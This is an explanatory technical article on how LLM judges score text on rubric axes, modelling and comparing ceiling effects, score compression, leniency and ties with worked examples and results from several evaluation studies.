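# Ceiling effects and score compression on the rubric axes used by LLM judges

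## How an LLM judge scores text on a rubric

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text. Some judges are general-purpose models given a grading prompt, and others are trained specifically for grading. Researchers and companies use them for text that no program can check against an answer key, such as a summary, medical advice or a short story, which can be better or worse in many ways at once. Human graders can assess such text, but they are slow, and every additional response adds to the cost.

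Most judges work from a rubric, which *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines as a scoring instrument made up of criteria, which state what the grader evaluates, and descriptions of the levels of performance. An axis is a single criterion with its own scale, and an anchor is the written description of what a given mark on that axis requires. Some axes allow only yes or no, while others have ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. *Autorubric* also allows unordered categories, which it uses for response length. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives the text one overall mark. With an analytic rubric, it gives a mark on each axis, which shows where the text falls short.

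In pointwise scoring, the judge receives and scores one text at a time, whereas in pairwise comparison it receives two and picks the better one. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pointwise scoring matters most in applications that need an absolute judgment, such as rubric-based grading, educational feedback and reward modelling.

### One grading call

Suppose a model has answered the instruction "Explain to a twelve-year-old why the Moon has phases", and a developer wants to know how well a child could follow the answer. The developer writes an axis, invented here for illustration, under the name "Clarity for the reader":

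- **1:** The child could not follow the explanation at all.
- **2:** The child could follow single sentences but not how they connect.
- **3:** The main idea comes across, but a necessary step or term goes unexplained.
- **4:** Every step follows from the last, though a sentence or two needs a second reading.
- **5:** The child could follow the explanation at first reading and retell it.

A program then assembles the prompt. The template in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) is typical. It describes the grading task, then gives the original instruction, the response, a reference answer that would earn a 5, the axis and its five anchors. The judge must write feedback and then an integer from 1 to 5. Ragas, an evaluation tool, works in much the same way. According to *RubriX* (2026), its judge returns the score whose description fits best, along with written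 feedback. Because the level descriptions are in the prompt, every call processes the whole rubric again, and the cost rises with the number and length of the descriptions.

Anchors, which describe what a given score means, can bring a judge's scores somewhat closer to human ones. Yamauchi and colleagues sampled five scores for each response, averaged them, and measured the correlation with human scores on BIGGEN-Bench, a collection of nine kinds of task with hand-written criteria. With the full prompt, the correlation was 0.666 for GPT-4o and 0.641 for Llama-3.1-70B. Without the evaluation criteria, it fell to 0.591 and 0.555. Removing the reference answer instead lowered it less. A prompt with anchors for only 1 and 5 did about as well as one with anchors for all five scores. Both judges date from 2024, and newer models may use intermediate anchors better, but the result suggests that a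 carefully worded description of a 4 may not change which texts receive a 4.

The choice of scale also affects the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the responses, the criteria and the judge (GPT-5-mini) fixed, changed only the scale, and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the average converted score was 97.4 when the judge used a scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 with a scale from 0 to 100, and 89.9 with an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48. A shift in the average need not change which response ranks higher, but a score of 93 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale that produced it.

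A developer scoring text on several axes can make one call per axis or request all the scores in a single call. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, include a single-call prompt that lists instruction following, informativeness, honesty and truthfulness, each with short anchors from 1 to 5, and asks for four integers in a row. This takes less compute because the judge processes the text only once. Rao and Callison-Burch default to a separate call for each axis to reduce the halo effect, in which an overall impression of a text influences its score on each axis.

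*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared grading all of a rubric's criteria in one call with grading each in a separate call. It used medical and scientific questions, and counted a judgment as correct if it matched the majority vote of three stronger models. Grading all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also led the smaller of the two judges, a model with 3 billion parameters, to pass more criteria at every position in the rubric, especially early and in the middle. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

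### From probabilities to a single mark

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a digit. Before each token the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and higher logits mean more likely tokens. At the point where the mark is due, the logits of interest are those for the permitted marks. If $z_k$ is the logit for mark $k$ on a scale from 1 to $K$, the probability of that mark among the permitted ones is

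$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the most likely mark.

The model assigns a probability to each possible mark, but the user sees only a single integer derived from those probabilities. The software can sample, drawing a mark at random according to the probabilities, or it can always take the most likely mark, which is called greedy decoding. Practice varies between studies. Girrbach and colleagues sampled ratings at a temperature of 0.7 when they studied how much repeated ratings differ, while the short-answer grader in *Taming Variability* (2025) used a temperature of 0.2.

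Either way, information goes missing. Take two explanations of the Moon's phases, with these invented probabilities on the clarity axis:

| Mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Explanation B | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The judge's probabilities clearly favour A, whose second most likely mark is a 5, while B's is a 3. Greedy decoding still gives both a 4. *TrustJudge* (2025) states formally that taking the most likely mark maps distinct distributions to the same score and discards their information about uncertainty. Sampling one mark for each explanation sometimes separates them, but at random. With these numbers, A scores higher in 60 per cent of draws, B scores higher in 6 per cent, and they tie in 34 per cent. A probability-weighted score, which averages the marks weighted by their probabilities, would give A 4.35 and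 B 3.65.

Writing an explanation before the mark narrows the judge's distribution over possible marks. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 9, with and without a brief explanation first. On the RewardBench dataset, the average standard deviation of the distribution was about 0.8 marks without the explanation and about 0.3 with it. The mark has to fit the explanation already written, so most of the spread disappears. Some of the uncertainty moves into the explanation, so a second run that samples a different explanation may well end in a different mark.

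Whether the reasoning improves the marks is less clear. Yamauchi and colleagues found almost no difference for GPT-4o when the prompt contained full criteria and a reference answer (a correlation of 0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without). Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the verdict before the critique, and used the verdicts to train small models. That order gave the best average performance in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that when the critique comes first, a weak judge's errors in it can carry over into the verdict.

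### Adding up the axes

Most applications need one number per text, so the marks on the separate axes have to become a total. The usual method is a weighted average. With marks $s_1, \dots, s_K$ on $K$ axes and weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, the total is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}.$$

The rubric in *Taming Variability*, for short answers to factual questions, gives correctness a weight of 0.60, faithfulness 0.20, completeness 0.15 and clarity 0.05. If each were marked from 1 to 5, an answer with 5 for correctness, 4 for faithfulness, 5 for completeness and 3 for clarity would get a total of 4.70. An answer with 4 for correctness and 5 for everything else would get 4.40. The weights reflect a judgment about what matters, so raising clarity from 1 to 5 would add only 0.20 to the total, a third of what one extra mark for correctness would add.

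On yes/no axes, each mark is 1 or 0, and the total is the weighted share of criteria that the text meets. Some rubrics also penalize specific faults with negative weights. Zhang and colleagues, like Rao and Callison-Burch, then divide the weighted sum by the sum of the positive weights alone. If a rubric has two merits worth 3 and 2 and a fault worth −1, a response with both merits and the fault scores (3 + 2 − 1) / 5, or 0.8. Rao and Callison-Burch also limit the result to between 0 and 1, so a response with many faults can't get a negative score.

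*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two ways to combine the marks. Explicit aggregation applies a formula of this kind to separate verdicts, while in implicit aggregation the judge receives all the criteria with their weights and returns one overall score. With the implicit method, the developer doesn't have to tune the weights but can't see how much each axis contributed. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) describes adding up the points for satisfied criteria as a common approach and replaces it with a statistical model from educational testing, which treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about a single underlying quality.

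### What people do with the scores

Evaluators can use a judge's scores to compare models. They run each model on the same prompts, have the judge score every response and combine the scores into one figure per model. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, pools the yes/no verdicts from all its questions and reports the percentage of criteria that each model met. Random errors on single responses tend to cancel out in the combined figure, and a judge that inflates all scores equally does not change the models' ranking.

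Rao and Callison-Burch report a test of three AI research assistants on 65 questions with 931 criteria. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave Gemini's system 0.692, OpenAI's 0.620 and Grok's 0.579. Another, Gemini 3 Flash, scored all three higher, at 0.810, 0.771 and 0.618, but ranked them in the same order. Even with 931 criteria, the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with the first judge.

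In best-of-N selection, a model generates N responses to one prompt, the judge scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The result depends on how the judge ranks the candidates for that prompt, especially the top ones, and errors don't average out as they can over hundreds of prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with N from 4 to 40. On average, the chosen response beat a single unselected response by 7.8 points at N = 4 and by 17.2 points at N = 40. A separate, stronger language model did the final grading, so the gain reflects agreement between judges more directly than human preference.

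The scores can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Zhang and colleagues have the model in training write eight responses to each question and use the judge's weighted total as the reward for each. Best-of-N doesn't need the rejected responses to be ranked correctly, but GRPO learns from the differences among all eight rewards, including their sizes. If all eight rewards are the same, the group provides no training signal, however good or bad the responses are.

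A pass/fail check needs much less precise scores than a total does. A developer who only wants to block explanations that a child could not follow can set a threshold at 3 on the clarity axis, and the check works as long as the judge can tell a 2 from a 3, even if it cannot tell a 4 from a 5. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge whose scores are used for both pass/fail verdicts and totals. It compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the answer to whether a response meets a criterion, and turns the difference between their logarithms into a value between 0 and 1. The cut-off for a pass/fail verdict is 0.5, so responses at 0.55 and 0.97 both pass. The total adds the values themselves, so it keeps the difference between those two responses.

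Comparing systems, picking the best of N and training all require ranking texts, and scores can be roughly right for every text without providing a ranking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an example from automatic scoring by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn a response into the correct text. A response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9, so the training algorithm ranks them as nearly equal within the group.

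LLM judges produce the same pattern when they give most of the texts under comparison the top mark on an axis, or nearly the top mark. Girrbach and colleagues found this in ratings of single responses. The axis then no longer separates better texts from worse ones, so the choice among them depends on random variation in the scores or on the axes where scores still differ, which are often the ones for style.

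## Ceiling effects, compression, leniency and ties told apart

A judge that gives nearly every text a 5 for clarity may mark too generously. It may also detect differences in clarity but give marks that barely differ. Or the texts may all be so clear that the scale has no higher mark for the best of them. These conditions often occur together, but they affect the ranking of texts differently, and correcting one can leave the others in place.

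### A model of a single mark

Let $q$ be the quality of a text on one axis, measured in marks. It is the score an ideal rater would give if the scale had fractions and no upper end. Before rounding, the judge's score is

$$y = a + bq + \varepsilon.$$

The constant $a$ shifts all scores up or down, $b$ is the rise in the judge's score for each extra mark of real quality, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero. The judge then gives the allowed mark nearest to $y$, so any $y$ above the top mark gets the top mark and any $y$ below the lowest mark gets the lowest. An ideal judge has $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and no noise.

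Severity is how far a judge's marks are, on average, below or above a reference rater's, and a lenient judge gives higher marks. Before rounding and cut-off, the average difference is $a + (b-1)\bar{q}$, where $\bar{q}$ is the average quality of the texts. When $b = 1$, this is just $a$, so a positive $a$ means leniency. A judge with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$ is neither lenient nor severe on texts whose average quality is 3.

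Score compression means that $b$ is below 1, so differences in scores are smaller than the differences in quality they should reflect. It can occur anywhere on the scale. A ceiling effect occurs at the top, where texts of different quality receive the same score because no higher score is available. Even an ideal judge produces a ceiling effect if the texts are good enough, since qualities of 5.6 and 6.3 both become a 5. For example, two explanations can both meet the top anchor for clarity even though one is clearer.

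Ties come from rounding, which merges scores near the same mark, and from the cut-off at the top of the scale, which merges all scores above it. The tie rate is the share of pairs of texts that receive equal scores. In a large set, it equals the sum of the squares of each mark's share, so if 80 per cent of texts get a 5 and the rest get a 4, 68 per cent of pairs are ties.

Discrimination is how reliably a higher score goes to the better text. Suppose the scale is fine enough to make rounding negligible, no text reaches the cut-off, and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each text. For two texts whose qualities differ by $\Delta$, the probability that the better one scores higher is

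$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b\,\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant $a$ has dropped out, and $b$ and $\sigma$ matter only through their ratio.

### Judges that rank well with odd marks

A lenient judge can rank texts perfectly. For example, a noiseless judge with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ gives four explanations of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4 marks of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are too high but in the right order. A fifth explanation of quality 5 would also get a 5 and tie with the fourth. In this model, leniency harms the ranking only when it raises texts of different quality to the top mark.

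A heavily compressed judge can rank perfectly too, provided there is no noise and the scale is fine enough. With $a = 3.9$ and $b = 0.1$, texts of quality 1 to 5 get 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4. Rounded to whole marks, all five get a 4. Noise also causes ranking errors. If $\sigma$ is 0.3, the judge puts two neighbouring texts in the right order only 59 per cent of the time, even with decimals, whereas a judge with $b = 1$ and the same noise does so 99 per cent of the time. If compression shrank the noise by the same factor as the differences, it would not reduce this accuracy.

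A judge with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$ compresses scores toward the middle. It gives a 4 to a text of quality 5 and a 2 to a text of quality 1. It never gives the top mark, so the scale's upper limit has no effect, but its whole-number marks fall on only three levels, so ties are common.

The table below applies the model, without noise, to six invented texts. The values of $a$ and $b$ stand in brackets.

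| | Quality | Ideal (0; 1) | Lenient (1; 1) | Compressed to the middle (1.5; 0.5) | Lenient and compressed (3; 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1.6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Text B | 2.4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Text C | 3.0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Text D | 3.8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Text E | 4.4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Text F | 4.9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Share at top mark | | 17% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Tie rate | | 13% | 27% | 27% | 40% |
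| Standard deviation | | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Slope on quality | | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| AUROC, D–F against A–C | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Two of the judges give half the texts a 5, for different reasons. The lenient judge's unrounded scores for E and F are 5.4 and 5.9, so the cut-off at 5 makes them equal, and a scale with tenths would still give both 5.0. The lenient and compressed judge's unrounded scores for the same texts are 4.76 and 4.96, so only rounding makes them equal, and a scale with tenths would separate them into 4.8 and 5.0.

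### The limits of each measure

The share of texts at the top mark is the easiest measure to compute because it requires no human marks. It is zero for the judge that compresses marks toward the middle, even though that judge ties as many pairs as the lenient one. It also does not distinguish ties caused by rounding from ties caused by the cut-off.

The standard deviation of the scores is low under both compression and a ceiling. EQ-Bench's *Judgemark*, a test of how well models judge creative writing, calls it a "rough proxy for discriminative power", but noise also raises it. A judge that picked marks from 1 to 5 at random would have a standard deviation of 1.41, higher than the ideal judge's in the table. In *Judgemark*, each judge scores the writing of 19 models on 36 criteria, and the standard deviation makes up only a quarter of the judge's final score. Correlations with two external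 rankings of the models make up half, and the remaining quarter is an F-statistic, which compares the variation between models with the variation within each model's texts.

The tie rate has a similar weakness, because the random judge would tie only 20 per cent of pairs, fewer than the lenient judge, but would put half of the remaining pairs in the wrong order.

The slope from regressing the judge's scores on human marks comes closest to measuring $b$. Random noise in the judge's scores doesn't bias the slope, so a judge can have a slope near 1 and still be too erratic to rank two similar texts. A ceiling lowers the slope, which is why the lenient judge in the table has a slope of 0.74 even though its $b$ is 1. Errors in the human marks also lower it.

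AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires the texts to be divided into a better and a worse group. It is the probability that a random text from the better group scores higher than a random text from the worse one, with ties counting as half. It suits yes/no criteria. On two sets with such criteria, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86 for Jev, a grading model that returns probabilities over the permitted answers and writes no text. But AUROC ignores the order within each group. The lenient and compressed judge in the table has an AUROC of 1.00 but still cannot choose among D, E and F, as best-of-N selection requires.

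### Severity in an essay audit

Correlation with human marks, perhaps the most common check on a judge, is unaffected by $a$ as long as no scores are rounded or cut off. It is also unaffected by compression if the noise shrinks by the same factor as the differences. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how much severity can go undetected as a result. In this audit, whose hypotheses and decision rules were registered before data collection, twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on five competencies, worth 200 points each, for a total between 0 and 1000.

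The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. The gap between the two judges was 219 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 212 to 226. Their correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53, and all twelve judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56. The human scores came from public essay-correction platforms that don't identify their raters, so the human baseline is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the gap between the judges.

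Only one of the twelve judges was lenient, so leniency is not a general trait of language models that grade text. Human raters also differ in severity, but trained raters differ much less. On ASAP, a collection of English student essays with two trained raters per essay, the raters' averages differed by about 1 per cent of the score range, while the judges' averages differed by 15 to 33 per cent. A range over eleven judges will naturally exceed the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the judges.

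A constant offset does not change how a single judge ranks essays, but it can change many pass/fail decisions. With the pass mark at 600 points, the severe judge Nova Lite failed 56 per cent of all essays when their human scores would have passed them. Subtracting an average offset, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced that share to 10 per cent, but another 16 per cent of essays then passed when they should have failed.

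### Compression in the same audit

Sunkavalli also sorted the Portuguese essays into fifths by their human scores. The judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth and 216 below on the strongest. The pattern looks like a $b$ well below 1, but regression to the mean would produce part of it without any compression. An essay can land in the top fifth partly because its human rater was generous, and a judge that doesn't share that error will score it lower. The reverse happens in the bottom fifth. Sunkavalli therefore treats the two figures as upper bounds from an exploratory analysis.

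Because ASAP has two trained raters, Sunkavalli could run a cleaner check, grouping the essays by the first rater's score and comparing the judges with the second rater, whose errors did not affect the grouping. All eleven judges still showed compression on two of the four essay sets. A third set showed none, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the pattern reversed and the judges were relatively more generous to the better essays. Compression is therefore real on some essay sets, and a developer would have to test for it on each new rubric.

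A straight-line correction fitted to some human-scored essays would remove the error if $a$ and $b$ were its only sources. On the ENEM essays, the typical error (the root mean square difference from the human score, averaged over judges) was 191 points without correction. Subtracting each judge's average offset reduced it to 160. Fitting the slope as well reduced it to 154, a further improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from something other than severity or straight-line compression, and some of it comes from the human scores themselves.

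Repeated scoring separates two parts of $\varepsilon$ in the model above. Individual judges' stable disagreements about particular essays accounted for about 14 per cent of the variance in total scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same judge on the same essay accounted for about 8 per cent. Averaging several runs reduces only the differences between runs, because a judge that undervalues an essay tends to undervalue it every time.

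### A severe, compressed judge that ranks like a human

Rao and Callison-Burch measured slopes directly on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had marked each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. The human label for each trait was the average of the two ratings, rounded to a whole level, with halves rounded up. The comparison covered 258 essays, or 1,548 labels. The judges were three language models and two versions of Jev. Jev Choice takes the most probable level, and Jev Score rounds the probability-weighted average.

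When the human label rose by one level, the judge's level rose by an average of 0.29 for Jev Score and 0.44 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the other judges in between. Errors in the labels pull this slope below 1 even for a judge with no compression, so Rao and Callison-Burch ran the same regression on one human rater against the other and got 0.50.

They add that this comparison understates the judges' compression, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that each rating is the true quality plus an independent error, that quality has variance $V$ across essays and that the error has variance $N$. The slope of one rating on the other is then

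$$\frac{V}{V+N} = 0.50,$$

which makes $N$ equal to $V$. Averaging two ratings halves the error variance, so against the average of both raters an uncompressed judge would have a slope of

$$\frac{V}{V+N/2} = \frac{1}{1.5} \approx 0.67.$$

On these assumptions, and ignoring the rounding, the judges' slopes of 0.29 to 0.44 correspond to a $b$ of roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

The same judges were also severe. The human labels placed 36.3 per cent of cases at levels 4 and 5, while no judge placed more than 4.2 per cent there. Rounding halves up in the human labels explains some of the gap, since only 25.4 per cent of the individual ratings were that high. The shortfall grew with the quality of the essay, as expected under compression. Jev Choice scored the weakest group of essays 1.02 levels too low and the strongest group 1.63 levels too low.

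Jev Choice matched the human label exactly in 13.4 per cent of cases. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every prediction, exact matches rose to 50.4 per cent, close to the 51.4 per cent agreement between human raters. This shift doesn't change the slope, except through predictions already at the end of the scale, and it doesn't improve the ranking. Averaged over the traits, Jev Choice had a rank correlation of 0.481 with the mean of the two raters, compared with 0.483 between the two raters. The comparison somewhat favours Jev Choice, because a mean of two ratings is less noisy than a single rating. Still, Jev Choice ordered the essays about as well as a single trained rater did, even though it almost never used the top two levels.

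### Good texts or undetected differences

When a judge gives nearly all 5s, the texts may all meet the top anchor, so that every 5 is correct. Or some texts may fall short, and the judge either fails to detect it or is too lenient to mark them down. The marks alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. One test is to give the same judge texts that are likely to be worse.

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, made this comparison as a check on a larger study in 27 languages. Their main experiment used mostly gold references, the human-written translations, summaries and answers that come with a dataset. Average marks for question answering and translation were both above 4.5 out of 5. They then gave some of the same judges language model outputs from AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages. The table pools translation and summarization.

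| Judge | Gold references: mean | Standard deviation | System outputs: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 | 0.68 | 3.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.42 | 0.61 | 3.35 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.31 | 0.72 | 3.32 | 1.18 |

All three judges gave lower and more varied marks to the system outputs. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the high marks came from the choice of texts and not from an inability to discriminate. The result shows that the judges don't give high marks to everything. It is weaker evidence that they can tell better outputs from worse ones, because the larger spread could be noise and the table doesn't show whether the worse outputs got the lower marks. The researchers also tested this more directly, on 12,565 machine translations into African languages. Rank correlations between the judges' marks and human scores ran from 0.22 to 0.46,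 depending on the judge and the prompt, so the judges did detect differences in quality, but far from reliably.

Another judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave the gold answers in question answering an average of 2.29 with the plainest prompt. Under other prompts, its marks for the same answers were in line with those of the other judges. A low mark can therefore come from a combination of judge and prompt, even when the text is good.

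Marks crowded at the top also distort some measures of agreement. Mehrabi and colleagues found that Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, fell toward zero on the gold references although raw agreement was substantial. Suppose two judges each give a 5 to 95 of 100 texts and a 4 to the other five, and no text gets a 4 from both. They agree on 90 texts, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is slightly negative. Near the ceiling, a kappa around zero may reflect the lack of variation in the marks more than serious disagreement between judges.

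### Saturated axes and saturated benchmarks

An axis is saturated when nearly all the texts being compared get the top mark. Saturation depends on the judge and the set of texts as well as the axis, so the same axis may separate a weaker set well. Researchers also call benchmarks saturated, but then they are describing how models score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models cannot be told apart statistically and their scores are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the models cannot be told apart but their scores are not near that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may outscore the rest again.

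Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, $s_1 - s_5$, with its standard error:

$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^{2}\right].$$

A value near 1 means that the top five models score within measurement error of each other. By this index, 29 of 60 language model benchmarks had high or very high saturation (a value of at least 0.7). The formula does not test separately for a ceiling, so models bunched at a low score can also produce a high value.

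The index also depends on how its designers estimate the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items, not the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top scores are 92 and 90 per cent on 10,000 questions, the calculation uses 100 as the number of questions and gives an index of 0.78. With all 10,000, the index would be practically zero. When they tried the full count on their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 per cent stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. The figure of 29 is therefore less firm than the ranking. They also warn that scores from LLM judges require their own estimates of uncertainty.

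An axis can be saturated while the benchmark built on it still separates models. Suppose that one model gets the top mark for clarity on 92 per cent of its responses and another on 88 per cent, over 2,000 independent responses each. If the two models' results on any one prompt are independent, both responses will get the top mark about 81 per cent of the time, and the axis can't be used to choose between them. Over the whole benchmark, the four-percentage-point gap is more than four standard errors, which is enough to rank the models. Conversely, an axis can separate good responses from bad ones without separating the models, as when marks range from 1 to 5 but both models have the same average.

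## How often judges give top marks, and why

LLM judges give most responses high marks on some tasks and axes but not on others. Girrbach and colleagues found high marks on general chat responses. They took 5,000 prompts from the Tülu preference mixture, a public training set that pairs a response GPT-4 preferred with one it rejected. Twelve judges, three of them trained specifically for grading, rated every response ten times on a 1-to-5 scale and ten times on a 1-to-10 scale. Each judge saw one response at a time, without a reference answer, and gave it one overall mark covering qualities from instruction following to safety.

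On the ten-point scale, preferred responses often averaged above 8, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 72B and Selene-1, one of the trained judges, gave rejected responses averages between 7 and 8. Two or three higher marks were available, so these averages suggest compression near the top of the scale more than a true ceiling.

### Ties on the five-point scale

For the 1-to-5 scale, Girrbach and colleagues report strict and lenient agreement with GPT-4's preferences. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the preferred response higher. Lenient agreement also counts ties, so the difference between the two is the share of ties. In the remaining pairs, the judge scored the rejected response higher.

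The last three columns below follow from the two agreement figures by arithmetic. All numbers are percentages.

| Judge | Strict | Lenient | Ties | Rejected response higher | Untied pairs in GPT-4's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 50.0 | 93.8 | 43.8 | 6.2 | 89 |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1 | 92.6 | 42.5 | 7.4 | 87 |
| GLM4 32B | 39.8 | 91.3 | 51.5 | 8.7 | 82 |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4 | 91.6 | 62.2 | 8.4 | 78 |
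| Qwen3 14B | 40.9 | 88.0 | 47.1 | 12.0 | 77 |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.1 | 88.5 | 51.4 | 11.5 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35.7 | 87.5 | 51.8 | 12.5 | 74 |
| ExaOne3.5 32B | 29.1 | 86.2 | 57.1 | 13.8 | 68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5 | 75.3 | 42.8 | 24.7 | 57 |
| Selene-1 8B | 23.3 | 82.2 | 58.9 | 17.8 | 57 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9 | 85.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 | 55 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 20.6 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 19.1 | 52 |

Every judge scored at least 42 per cent of pairs as ties, and eight of the twelve did so for more than half. If ties were settled by coin toss, InternLM2.5 20B would choose GPT-4's preferred response 51.4 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

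The tie rate doesn't separate good judges from bad ones, though. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B tied nearly the same share of pairs, but the smaller model preferred the wrong response more than three times as often. When Selene-1 70B and Llama 3 70B gave the two responses in a pair different marks, they nearly always agreed with GPT-4, so their main weakness was frequent ties. The four judges at the bottom of the table were of little use even when they gave the two responses different marks.

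Random variation affects all these figures. When judges rated the same response repeatedly, the most consistent gave their most frequent rating 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and the least consistent only 40 to 50 per cent. Some of the untied pairs therefore differ only by chance, and the judge would usually give both responses the same score.

GPT-4's preferences can also be wrong, so some of the judges' apparent errors will be GPT-4's. If GPT-4 chose between two nearly equal responses, a tie may be the right verdict. But all twelve judges rated the same pairs, so neither problem explains the large differences among them.

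### Four judges on the same mathematics

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, gave four judges the same solutions to 70 research-level mathematics problems written by university mathematicians. Each problem had one expert solution and nine solutions by language models, four of them correct and five incorrect. Human reviewers had checked the final answer and derivation of every model solution. The judges marked from 1 to 10, with 10 reserved for a complete, fully correct and rigorous solution.

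A perfect judge would have given a 10 to no more than half of these solutions. The marks from Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B nevertheless clustered near 10, more heavily for the larger model. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B spread their marks across the scale. All four judges were given the same solutions, prompt and anchors, so the clustering must come from the Qwen judges.

The concentration of top marks affected the ranking less than you would expect from the histograms. Each judge scored every solution 64 times. With these repeated ratings, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect solutions was 0.69 for Qwen3-235B and 0.66 for Qwen3-30B, compared with 0.71 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.69 for GPT-OSS-20B. Averaging can reveal differences that a single rating hides, because a solution that gets a 10 in 60 of 64 runs ranks above one that gets a 10 in only 50. If an application collected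 only one rating per solution, two such solutions would usually tie.

The Qwen judges did somewhat worse at the top of the ranking, the part that matters most for best-of-N selection. Their highest-ranked solution was correct for 63 and 61 per cent of problems, compared with 67 and 72 per cent for the GPT-OSS judges. With only 70 original problems, gaps of this size could be due to chance.

### Two saturated axes in lesson plans

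Girrbach's and Son's judges gave one overall mark, so we can't tell from their results which rubric axis saturates. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports marks for each axis. It compares three ways to generate a school lesson activity: a single simple prompt, a sequence of specialised agents, and a group of agents that discuss and revise one another's drafts. Four Gemini models each used all three methods on ten learning objectives, producing 120 activities. An LLM judge, which the paper doesn't name, marked them on four axes from an established American school rubric.

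All 120 activities got the top mark of 3 for both alignment with the learning objectives and active learning. The reported averages imply that 115 also got a 3 for the clarity of requirements for student interaction. Only the marks for teacher feedback varied much, with averages from 1.9 to 2.6, and they accounted for nearly all the differences in the totals. Similarly, on a second rubric with 17 criteria, marks for the four criteria on clarity and alignment added up to exactly 16.0 for every combination of model and method, while marks for cognitive demand varied.

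Twenty practising teachers marked the activities from one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same four axes. Their marks differed significantly between the three methods only for active learning (p = 0.014), where the judge had found no difference at all. This is weak evidence that the judge missed something, because a standard correction for testing four axes would raise the p-value to 0.056, and the teachers barely agreed with one another on this axis (Fleiss' kappa = 0.05). Their marks were also near the top of the scale, with average totals between 9.05 and 10.05 out of 11.

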